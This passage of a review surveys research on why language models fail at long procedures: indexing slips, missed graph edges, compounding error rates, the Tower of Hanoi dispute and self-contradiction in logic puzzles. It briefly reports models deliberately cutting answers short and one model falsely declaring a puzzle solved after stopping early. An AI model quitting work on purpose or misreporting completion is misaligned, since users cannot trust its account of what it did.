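All of these are small open models, and the main experiments used short chains of thought without backtracking. The study's only reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, improved from 43.6% to 47.6% on three tasks, and its responses became about 14% shorter. Nobody has shown that the same competition explains errors in frontier models.

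### Positions in a program

A program makes the position explicit, because it refers to items by number. In Abdollahi and colleagues' study of code execution, 127 of the 1,400 failures on valid inputs (about 9%) were indexing errors. The four models made about 17,000 attempts, so fewer than 1% failed for this reason.

Claude 4 Sonnet made 52 of these errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash 35, DeepSeek-R1 29 and OpenAI's model 11. The OpenAI model is mostly named as o4-mini in the paper, but as GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini in some tables and passages, so it is unclear which model made the 11 errors.

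In one of the indexing errors, Gemini mistook two neighbouring elements, s[13] and s[14], for the same one and missed a change between them. In terms of the three operations, it may have failed to move on from s[13], or moved on and fetched the old item again, either of which would give the same value.

Another case involves the direction of movement. The program contained this line:

`for i in range(-11, 0, -1)`

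The three numbers are the start, the stopping point and the step. Starting at −11 and subtracting 1 each time leads away from 0, so Python does not run the loop. Claude took the loop to produce −11, −10 and so on up to −1, which would mean eleven passes instead of none. The model applied the wrong rule for moving from one position to the next rather than overlooking an item in a long list, so the mistake would arise just as easily with a much shorter loop.

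The total of 127 leaves out some errors in which a model loses its place, because the study counted skipped statements separately. It found 113 skipped-statement failures, 60 of them Claude's. Measuring how often models lose their place in a program would require going back to the traces and counting both kinds of error.

### Missing an edge in a graph

A program states which position comes next. In a graph, a model has to search for it. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, gave models a list of directed edges and asked for a path from one node to another. An edge (1, 4) leads from node 1 to node 4. Take this invented list:

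(5, 3), (1, 4), (3, 7), (4, 6), (1, 2), (2, 5)

There is a path from 1 to 7, which goes through 2, 5 and 3. A model could nevertheless reason as follows:

> 1. The only edge from 1 is (1, 4).
> 2. The only edge from 4 is (4, 6).
> 3. No edge starts at 6.
> 4. There is no path from 1 to 7.

Step 1 misses the edge (1, 2). Steps 2 and 3 are true, and step 4 follows from the three steps before it, but the conclusion is false. A reader who checked only whether each step follows from the last would find nothing wrong. The missing edge is also harder to spot than a false one. A reader can confirm that (1, 4) exists by finding it once, but has to check the entire list to confirm that it is the *only* edge from node 1.

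Rameshkumar and colleagues found this pattern when they read DeepSeek-R1's traces on large graphs. They examined 20 traces that wrongly reported no path and 20 that gave an incorrect path. A trace could contain more than one kind of error.

| Error | Traces reporting no path | Traces giving a wrong path |
|---|---|---|
| Omits a necessary edge partway through | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Misses an edge from the starting node | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
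| Invents an edge | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

In one trace the model found an edge from node 220 and added, "That's the only one with 220 as the start." It had missed another, and so ruled out the correct branch at the outset. After such an omission it usually explored the wrong branch correctly and reported that no path existed. To give a complete but incorrect path, it generally had to invent an edge as well, and 11 of the 20 wrong paths contained both an omission partway through and an invented edge. These examples of how the model failed were hand-picked from very hard graphs, so they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

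The graphs come from DeepRD, a dataset that Rameshkumar and colleagues built because existing tests had become too easy. On the hard part of an older benchmark, NLGraph, o3-mini found a correct path 99% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 96%. In those graphs, a model rarely has to look more than two steps ahead to choose the right first edge. DeepRD can require looking hundreds of steps ahead, and at that distance every tested model's accuracy fell to or near zero.

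Hard graphs require a model both to search among branches and to find edges in the list. To help separate the two, Rameshkumar and colleagues also tested graphs in which each node leads to just one other, so the model only needs to find the edge that begins at its current node. Accuracy still fell on long chains, but all the models were nearly perfect when the input gave the chain in the order of travel.

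Rameshkumar and colleagues take this as evidence that the models are short of reasoning ability rather than tokens. The result also supports the narrower conclusion that much of the difficulty lies in finding the next edge, because the path was equally long in both versions and only the location of the next edge changed. With an ordered list, a model can read straight on from one edge to the next without searching.

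The form of the list matters too. The researchers turned the same graphs into sentences such as "If someone is a cat, then they are a mammal" and asked only for the next step in a proof. The reasoning models began to fail when they had to look between 10 and 64 steps ahead, compared with roughly 100 to 200 for lists of edges. Their accuracy settled near one half with two possible next steps and near one quarter with four, as guessing would give. The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and current models probably have higher limits.

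### Swapping neighbours in a list

In the tasks so far, the list stays the same. If each step changes the list, the model has to rewrite it every time, and a mistake carries into the next step. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested this with puzzles in which a model must put a list in order by swapping neighbouring items. In one example, the model must turn 3 1 4 2 5 into 1 2 3 4 5, with positions numbered from 0.

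| Step | Positions swapped | List the model wrote | Correct list | What follows from the model's previous list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 3 4 2 5 | 1 3 4 2 5 | 1 3 4 2 5 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 4 2 3 5 | 1 4 3 2 5 | 1 4 3 2 5 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | 1 4 3 2 5 | 1 4 2 3 5 | 1 4 3 2 5 |

At step 2, the 3 and the 4 should change places. The 4 lands in the right position, but the 3 goes one place too far and changes places with the 2 as well. Step 3 then carries out its swap correctly on the wrong list. (Swapping positions 1 and 2 also took the list further from its target, but that is a mistake in planning the route and not in tracking the list.)

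The list the model wrote at step 2 is the correct list for step 3. The model may have confused the positions of two neighbours, as Guo and colleagues suggest, or it may have carried out the next swap before announcing it. One trace is not enough to tell which happened.

This coincidence also exposes a weakness in one of the paper's measures. Guo and colleagues measure how far a trace has drifted by comparing the set of lists the model has written with the set of correct lists. They divide the number of lists that appear in both sets by the number that appear in either. After step 3 the two sets in this example are identical, so the measure gives a perfect score of 1 even though the last two lines are wrong. Comparing the lists line by line would reveal both errors.

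Guo and colleagues grade an answer by applying the model's swaps to the original list and checking the resulting list, so wrong intermediate lists do not directly count against the model. They hurt its answer indirectly, by leading it to choose the wrong next swap.

Guo and colleagues sorted 2,847 failed traces into five groups. The traces came from twelve models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, and from eight kinds of task, including the swapping puzzles, simulated programs, web navigation and database queries. Depth is the number of operations in the shortest solution.

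| Failure | Depth up to 10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 | Over 40 | All traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item in the wrong position | 42% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 31% | 35% |
| Operation carried out wrongly | 31% | 28% | 26% | 25% | 24% | 27% |
| Stopping too early | 18% | 20% | 21% | 22% | 23% | 21% |
| Going in circles | 5% | 9% | 12% | 13% | 14% | 11% |
| Impossible state | 4% | 5% | 6% | 7% | 8% | 6% |

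Misplaced items are the largest group of failures at every depth, but they are hard to separate from the next group. The faulty swap in the example both puts an item in the wrong position and carries out an operation wrongly. It is safer to count the two groups together, and they make up 73% of failures on the shortest problems and 55% on the longest.

Despite that decline, models may misplace items more often on long problems, because the percentages are shares of the failures, and failures become much more common as problems grow. GPT-4o failed on about 12% of swapping puzzles with a depth of up to 10 and on 86% of those with a depth of 41 to 50. If the shares in the table applied to it, misplaced items would have caused failures on about 5% of the short puzzles and 27% of the long ones.

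A model can also lose its place by going in circles. In one trace, from step 15 onward, a model alternated between 2 1 3 5 4 6 8 7 and 2 1 5 3 4 6 8 7 by repeatedly swapping the 3 and the 5. It made each swap correctly but did not keep track of which lists it had already tried.

These shares are approximate. The sample gives equal weight to short and long problems, so it does not reflect how often each failure occurs overall. Its size is also hard to explain, because the 2,880 traces before exclusions are exactly 30 for each of 96 combinations of model and task, yet the paper says some combinations yielded fewer than others.

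### Attention as a possible cause

Guo and colleagues attribute these errors to attention that becomes more diffuse as the trace grows. If a model spreads its attention over more earlier text, it receives a weaker signal from the line that holds the current list. They measure the spread by the entropy of the attention weights, given here in bits. Attention divided evenly among 16 positions has an entropy of 4 bits, and each additional bit means twice as many positions.

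In Llama 3.3 70B, attention entropy averaged 4.2 bits and rose by 0.023 bits with each step. Over 30 steps, the increase is 0.7 bits, equivalent to spreading attention over 1.6 times as many positions. In five open-weight models, more diffuse attention correlated with lower accuracy, with coefficients between −0.68 and −0.74.

This hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. Attention spreads and accuracy falls as a trace gets longer, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Some of the spreading is inevitable, because a longer text has more positions to attend to. The paper estimates that the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that its model requires. It attributes the rest to a loss of attention to the relevant earlier tokens, which it did not measure. It also did not test whether sharpening a model's attention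 would reduce its mistakes.

Li and colleagues intervened on attention, and their results point to a more specific fault than diffuse attention. The name on the correct line was among the top few candidates in the heads they examined, and switching off a single head often restored it. If the signal from that line had simply faded among 50 others, the name should have been hard to distinguish from the rest. Their detailed evidence comes from small models on short, rigidly formatted traces, so diffuse attention could still be an important cause of errors in longer ones.

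## How errors grow with the number of steps

A model can lose track of its position, fetch the wrong item or write a wrong value at any step of a procedure. Long procedures therefore fail more often than short ones, even if no single step is hard.

### The compounding formula

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that a slip at one step makes a slip at another neither more nor less likely, and that the model never repairs a mistake. The chance of getting all n steps right is then

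P(n) = pⁿ.

To find the length H at which the model has an even chance of success, set p to the power H equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p.

| Accuracy per step | Length with a 50% chance of success | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 steps | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 99% |

When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate per step doubles the task length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this relation to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Improving accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it lets a model handle tasks ten times as long. Task length can therefore keep doubling even as the gains in accuracy per step shrink.

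The formula's accuracy depends on assumptions that do not always hold. Models sometimes correct themselves, and some right answers follow wrong steps. Experiments are needed to determine whether the error rate stays constant.

### Arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi et al., 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on 55,000 arithmetic procedures. Each procedure starts from two numbers, S1 and S2, and every step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values, as in "S6 = S5 * S3". The prompt spells out every step, so the model has nothing to plan. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step procedures.

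With a constant error rate, the formula predicts that accuracy of 63% at 5 steps falls to 0.63¹⁹, or about 0.015%, at 95 steps, which is 19 times as many. This is less than a thousandth of the accuracy that Panda and colleagues measured.

Averaging over strong and weak models can produce such a gap. Imagine two models that both follow the formula exactly, one with 99% accuracy per step and the other with 80%:

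| | 5 steps | 95 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 99% accuracy per step | 95% | 38% |
| Model with 80% accuracy per step | 33% | 0% |
| Average | 64% | 19% |

The average is close to the real figures at both lengths. At 5 steps the weak model lowers the average, which makes the typical error rate look high, but at 95 steps all the successes come from the strong model. The real models also differed widely, with accuracy over all the procedures ranging from 1.5% for Mistral-7B to 60% for gpt-oss-120b.

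Accuracy was also 35 percentage points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. The median answer to the multiplication problems was about 6 × 10³¹, and the scoring required a match to three decimal places, so a model could fail many of these for reasons that have little to do with following the steps. But even when no value in the procedure reached 100, accuracy fell from 60% for procedures of 5 to 15 steps to 34% for those of 85 to 95.

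Other failures do not belong to any step. In one example, Olmo-3-7B skipped the procedure, whose result was 8, and answered "42", probably copying the sample answer in the prompt. Outputs with no answer in the required format made up 28.8% of the wrong answers at 5 steps and 43.1% at 95, or roughly a tenth and a third of all outputs. The instructions may have contributed to this, since they asked the model both to show every step and to output only the answer.

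Counting outputs without an answer as slips overstates the error rate per step. But leaving them out raises the formula's prediction for 95 steps only to about 0.1%, while the measured accuracy rises to about 30%. The mix of models and problems must therefore account for most of the gap between prediction and measurement.

### Where the first error falls

Panda and colleagues also checked the intermediate values of ten models that usually wrote out their steps. They counted a step as correct if it followed from the model's own earlier values to within 0.1%. The share of steps before the first error fell from 88.8% in 5-step procedures to 28.4% in 95-step procedures.

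This decline does not require later steps to be harder. With constant accuracy p, the average correct prefix of an n-step procedure is

(p + p² + … + pⁿ) / n.

At p = 0.96, this gives 89% for 5 steps and 25% for 95 steps, close to the measured values. The models completed about 27 correct steps before the first error in the long procedures, compared with 4.4 in the short ones. The match does not prove that the error rate is constant, because averaging over models with different error rates can mask a rise within each model.

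Arithmetic slips were the most common first error, but state-tracking slips rose from 22.5% of first errors at 5 steps to 36.3% at 95. In a state-tracking slip, the model uses the wrong earlier value, swaps the two values in a step or skips a step. Some of the arithmetic slips were only rough rounding. When Panda and colleagues allowed a deviation of 1% instead of 0.1%, Magistral-Small's correct prefix rose from 52% to 85%.

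They also varied how many of the preceding values a step could use. With a look-back of 1, each step can use only S2 and the value just computed, while with a look-back of 7 it can use S2 and any of the last seven values. The procedures are equally long, so this separates the effect of having to find the right value from the effect of the number of steps. For the ten models, accuracy fell from 32% to 22% and the correct prefix from 46% to 38%. Nearly all of the drop in the correct prefix occurred by a look-back of 4. Wrong earlier values made up 15% of first errors at a look-back of 1 and 22% to 26% at greater ones. The paper's introduction reports a larger average loss of accuracy, 24 percentage points across all 15 models, which is hard to reconcile with the detailed figures unless the largest models lost far more than the others.

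The study included no commercial frontier models, and the strongest open ones did much better than the average. On a subset of easier procedures, Kimi-K2.5 answered correctly 98.7% of the time.

### Looking up, adding and remembering

Sinha and colleagues studied a simpler procedure in more detail. They gave the model a dictionary in which 100 common words each stand for a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more words, adds their values to a running total and reports the new total. If the first words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the total is 57. If "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) come next, the total becomes −39.

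With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

Sinha and colleagues tested the parts of the task separately to find the source of the errors. The models could add pairs of numbers almost perfectly, and they could look up values almost perfectly for many turns. When they were given the numbers and had to add them to a running total, accuracy slowly declined, and it declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers. The models therefore struggle to keep a total up to date while doing something else, which testing lookup or addition alone would not reveal.

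### The effect of earlier mistakes

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, contrary to the assumption of a constant error rate. This could be because the text grew longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the history with totals, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

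When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered their accuracy. The largest models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. When the history contained wrong totals, the large models became less accurate too, and their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it occurs because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a series of wrong answers.

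Self-conditioning cannot explain the first error in a trace, because the history before that point contains no mistakes. For the same reason, it cannot lower the chance of an error-free run. It can only lead to more errors after the first. Later mistakes may therefore be partly caused by the first error even when they are new errors rather than inherited ones.

Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made the models less likely to continue a pattern. The setup also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new traces did not refer back to the earlier answers, which may also explain the result. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did not remove the effect in the Gemma 3 models, but their history included written steps containing errors, so the comparison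 does not show which explanation is right. Hiding older turns from a Gemma model without reasoning also helped, which suggests that the content of the context matters.

Reasoning also let models do much more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of words whose values a model could add up in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, none of the models they tested could handle more than six. The table shows the results for four reasoning models from 2025 and the error rate that the compounding formula implies.

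| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

A transformer can, in theory, add a list of numbers in parallel, so the additions may not all be successive steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a chain of matrix multiplications, which is thought to be harder to do in parallel. Without written steps, the models could not multiply even two matrices, and reasoning again produced a large improvement. Both tasks name each item with a different word, so each written step can use that word to identify its item.

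### Small errors that add up

Errors may also depart from the formula by building up before they become visible. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that attention weights are always slightly off. In a long text made up of a few kinds of token, the same fault recurs at every position, so its effects accumulate. The model still chooses the right token as long as the total error in its final vector stays below a threshold, but beyond that it can choose a wrong one.

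Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers. One, r, is a rate of noise per token, and the other, q, is the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²)),

where c is the length of the task. Below are the two formulas for a model that has a 50% chance of success at length 100:

| Length | Independent slips (pⁿ) | Accumulating error (q = 2) |
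|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

If errors accumulate, a model looks almost perfect on short tasks and then deteriorates quickly, although nothing about its method has changed. (In counting rows of identical items, accuracy drops more suddenly still.)

Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, using DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. They report that assuming independent slips fit the results poorly and that their formula fit most of them well, though it failed completely on one task. A formula with two adjustable numbers can match many smooth curves, so a good fit is only indirect evidence that faulty attention causes the errors.

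### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The question of what a sudden drop means became prominent in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models on four puzzles and concluded that the models suffer a "complete accuracy collapse" beyond a certain level of difficulty. The best-known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

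*BeyondBench* (2025) describes a failure on the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 127 moves. At move 23, the small model Qwen3-4B, with reasoning off, placed disk 5 on a peg that held the smaller disk 3. It made 40 more moves and then wrote that all the disks had arrived. It had stopped at move 63, the length of the shortest six-disk solution.

Shojaee and colleagues tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models. They allowed up to 64,000 tokens for the models whose traces they could read. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence of a basic limit on reasoning.

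Much of the suddenness comes from measuring difficulty in disks. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so under the compounding formula it roughly squares the chance of success. A model that makes one mistake in 200 moves would solve six disks 73% of the time, eight disks 28% and ten disks 0.6%. Twenty disks take just over a million moves, so for an even chance of solving that puzzle in one go, a model could make at most about one error in 1.5 million moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) therefore splits the work among many calls.

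The error rate is not constant across puzzles, however, and evidently depends on the number of disks. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40. If half of all runs failed by then at a constant rate per move, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only 58% of the time. It solved that puzzle nearly every time. It also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

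Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. It made three main objections:

- Long solutions do not fit. At about 10 tokens per move, an answer of 64,000 tokens has room for 12 disks but not for 13.
- Models cut their answers short on purpose. In a replication that Lawsen cites, one wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."
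- Some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, this is impossible, yet the study counted these cases as failures.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

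The objection about River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases in a revised version, along with all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The results for smaller puzzles still hold. Lawsen concedes that most models collapse before nine disks, well within the output limit, and attributes this to models stopping early. But stopping early produces an incomplete list of moves, and cannot explain an illegal move at step 40. Random sampling does not explain the errors either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely token, it failed at eight disks, where it had succeeded 18% of the time with sampling.

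The successful programs show that a model knows the rule for solving the puzzle, whereas the original test required it to apply the rule hundreds of times by hand. Sinha and colleagues also distinguish planning from execution. They point out that the models start out following the correct plan, so the later failures are more likely to be mistakes in carrying it out. Supplying the algorithm did not help, which fits this reading, since a model that already knows the rule gains little from seeing it again.

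Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position reached so far, so no answer had to be long. The model still began to fail at about eight disks, so output limits were not the whole cause. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks onward. Most of their moves were legal, but they went back and forth without reaching the goal.

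On solvable versions of River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini handled 100 pairs with a boat that holds four, which can take 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when a puzzle also requires a search. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran only ten trials of each version, which is enough to show these large differences but not to locate a threshold precisely.

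A retest from April 2026 found similar drops in newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than half beyond a certain difficulty, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. Stronger models have come out since, so the difficulty thresholds are probably out of date.

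Utsho and colleagues argue that a model that truly follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, and that a sudden collapse suggests brittle shortcuts. But in their own analysis of the Tower of Hanoi, they use the compounding formula to show that occasional slips cause a sharp collapse as the number of disks grows, even if the model always follows the right method. They also define the collapse threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest, but almost any declining curve has such a point, even a gentle one.

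An accuracy curve alone therefore cannot show whether a model chose the wrong move or lost track of the disks. In *LEAD* (2026), the prompt gives the solution strategy and the model writes each move and the resulting position, so a checker can test the choice of move and the position update separately.

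## Contradictions within a trace and between answers

Checking each move and position in a puzzle requires a program that implements the rules. A contradiction can reveal an error without such a program, because at least one of two conflicting statements must be false.

A model is logically consistent if all its statements can be true together. It contradicts itself within a trace when two steps cannot both be true, for example if it lists a fig at position 7 and later writes that position 7 holds some other fruit. It can also contradict itself between answers, when its replies to related questions cannot all be true, even if each reply looks sensible alone.

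### What consistency requires

Let a(P) be 1 if the model answers yes when asked whether P is true, and 0 if it answers no. For a relation R between two things, such as "is older than", consistency includes these requirements:

| Requirement | Formula | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | a(not P) = 1 − a(P) | Answering yes to both "Is 91 prime?" and "Is 91 not prime?" |
| Symmetry | a(x R y) = a(y R x) | Agreeing that Ann is Bob's cousin but denying that Bob is Ann's |
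| Transitivity | If a(x R y) = 1 and a(y R z) = 1, then a(x R z) = 1 | Agreeing that Ann is older than Bob and Bob older than Cy, but denying that Ann is older than Cy |

Symmetry applies only to relations that hold in both directions. "Is bigger than" does not, so a model that answers yes to both "Is A bigger than B?" and "Is B bigger than A?" contradicts itself.

A consistent model can still be wrong. If it answers yes to "Is a whale a fish?" and no to "Is a whale not a fish?", it satisfies the negation rule, but both answers are false. A model can also be accurate on most questions and still contradict itself. Suppose it answers 100 questions and their 100 negations and gets 180 of the 200 right, an accuracy of 90%. It never contradicts itself if the 20 errors fall on both questions in ten pairs, but it contradicts itself 20 times if they fall in 20 different pairs.

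*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models look for explanations, includes a case where models were often consistent but wrong. Eight models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, had to name the group behind a series of cyberattacks as evidence arrived over several turns. In 314 of 400 runs, the model named the same group at every turn. Only 79 of the 400 final answers were right, so at least 235 of those 314 runs were wrong throughout.

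### Steps that break their own assumption

Many traces split a problem into cases, each with its own assumption. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cy live in houses 1, 2 and 3, and Ann lives directly to the left of Cy. In this invented trace, a step contradicts the case it belongs to:

> 1. Ann and Cy are neighbours, so Bob lives in house 1 or house 3.
> 2. Case 1: Bob lives in house 1.
> 3. Ann is directly to the left of Cy, so Ann is in house 1 and Cy is in house 2.
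> 4. So in case 1, Cy is not in house 3.

Step 3 puts Ann in the house that step 2 gave to Bob. The same placement would be correct if Bob lived in house 3, so a reader who compared step 3 only with the clue would accept it. In case 1, Ann must live in house 2 and Cy in house 3, and the error in step 3 carries over into step 4.

The same kind of error occurs in the logic puzzle that Li and colleagues use to introduce ARBOR, their method of tracking what a trace has established. The contradiction comes 24 steps after the assumption, so comparing each step with its neighbours would miss it.

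Conflicting statements in a trace are not always a mistake. Suppose another clue in the example is that Cy does not live in house 3. A model could then correctly work out that case 1 puts Cy in house 3 and reject the case because it conflicts with the clue. This is a sound proof by contradiction. A trace may also contain statements that belong to different cases, or an early mistake that the model later withdraws. A search for pairs of incompatible sentences would flag all of these.

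Salimi and colleagues measured unresolved contradictions separately from backtracking, where a model revises earlier work. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, scored both at each point in the traces. Unresolved contradictions were more common in traces with wrong answers from the first steps on, before the models had settled on an explanation. Backtracking was also more common in those traces, but mainly around the middle. An early unresolved contradiction may therefore be a useful warning sign. However, Salimi and colleagues did not systematically test how accurately gpt-oss-120b scored the traces. They compared right and wrong traces within each dataset, but harder problems in a dataset could produce both more contradictions and more wrong answers.

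### Which contradictions accompany wrong answers

Li and colleagues measured how strongly different failures in a trace are associated with a wrong final answer. They report odds ratios. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). If p₁ is the chance of a wrong answer in traces that contain a failure, and p₀ the chance in traces that don't, then

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)].

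If 40% of the traces with a given failure end in a wrong answer, and 10% of those without it do, the odds of a wrong answer are 0.67 and 0.11. The odds ratio is therefore 6, although the probability is only four times as high. An odds ratio of 1 means no association between the failure and wrong answers.

The results below come from 11,718 traces by Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles, the 24 Game and planning problems. The analysis leaves out traces that ran out of tokens. The third column compares traces of equal length on the same kind of task, and the last compares right and wrong attempts at the same problem.

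| Failure | Traces that contain it | Odds ratio, same length and task | Odds ratio, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing to an answer that the trace's own results or the task contradict | 7% | 10.12 | 10.25 |
| Deriving something the established results do not permit | 74% | 2.90 | 4.57 |
| Recording a check result that the established results contradict | 48% | 1.70 | 1.19 |
| Rejecting a workable hypothesis for a false reason | 30% | 0.87 | 1.03 |

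If 10% of traces without a given failure ended in a wrong answer, an odds ratio of 10.12 would mean that 53% of traces with the failure did. An odds ratio of 2.90 would mean 24%, and 1.70 would mean 16%.

The highest figure is the least informative because ARBOR flags a final answer that fails the test for a correct solution, which is nearly the same thing as the wrong answer the flag is supposed to predict. When Li and colleagues counted only answers that the model committed to partway through and later revised, the odds ratio fell to 2.11. Within the same problem, it was 1.41, which is compatible with no association.

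For the other failures, the main difficulty is that a hard problem can cause both the failure and the wrong answer. Comparing attempts at the same problem removes this explanation. The association between impossible derivations and wrong answers then becomes stronger, while the association for false check results shrinks to 1.19, which could be due to chance. The attempts may still differ in other ways. For example, misreading a clue in one attempt could cause both an impossible derivation and a wrong answer.

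The failures also overlap. In the 24 Game, two thirds of the contradicted answers depended on an earlier impossible derivation, so the odds ratios do not measure separate causes and cannot be multiplied together.

ARBOR gives more direct evidence because it records which results each answer depends on. Most wrong answers in the 24 Game (65%) and the planning problems (79%) depended on an impossible derivation, compared with 1% and 13% of right answers. In the logic puzzles, 35% of wrong answers and 15% of right answers did. The model seldom caught these derivations. Its first later check rejected 5% of the impossible derivations in the logic puzzles, 24% in the 24 Game and 31% in the planning problems. It never checked most of the rest.

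About a quarter of all wrong answers did not depend on an impossible derivation, and some of these had no flagged failure in the reasoning behind them. When Li and colleagues read such traces, they often found a misread clue or starting position, followed by steps that looked sound. A search for contradictions within the trace would miss these errors, because the trace is internally consistent and conflicts only with the problem.

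Wrongly rejecting a workable hypothesis had no clear association with a wrong answer, and the model could still find a solution by another route. But it went back to the rejected hypothesis in only 5% of cases, and typically spent more than a third of the trace's tokens elsewhere.

### Missing and impossible cases

Wrongly rejecting a possibility matters more when the question asks for every case, because finding another valid case doesn't make up for the missing one. In the puzzle about the three houses, the single clue allows two arrangements: Bob-Ann-Cy and Ann-Cy-Bob. A model that lists only one has missed a case. If it also lists Ann-Bob-Cy, it has failed to reject an arrangement that contradicts the clue.

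Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this on a much larger scale in *HyperLogic*. Their main set contains 195 long Chinese logic puzzles, with an average of nearly five questions each. The questions ask, for example, which cases are possible, how many there are, or what must be true in all of them. Logic solvers computed the reference answers from formal versions of the puzzles. Seven models answered the questions without tools, at their highest reasoning settings, and another language model assigned each wrong answer to one of nine categories.

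| Model | Puzzles with every question right | Errors that miss valid cases | Errors that add invalid cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78% | 23% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74% | 42% | 12% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 50% | 14% |
| Grok 4.6 | 53% | 45% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 44% | 18% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 41% | 17% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 45% | 44% | 17% |

Missed and extra cases together make up 50% to 64% of each model's errors. Six of the models missed cases 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as they added them, while GPT-5.6 Sol did both about equally often. Misread rules account for another 12% to 26%.

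The paper suggests that most models rule out possibilities too early. This is plausible, but a model may also never have considered the missing case. The final answer is the same either way, so telling the two apart requires checking whether the model rejected the case in its trace. Missing cases are also harder than extra ones for a model to catch when it checks its work, because it can test an extra case against the rules but has to search again to find a missing one. The share of wrong answers under each label is approximate, since each answer received only one label and a misread rule can itself lead to a missing case.

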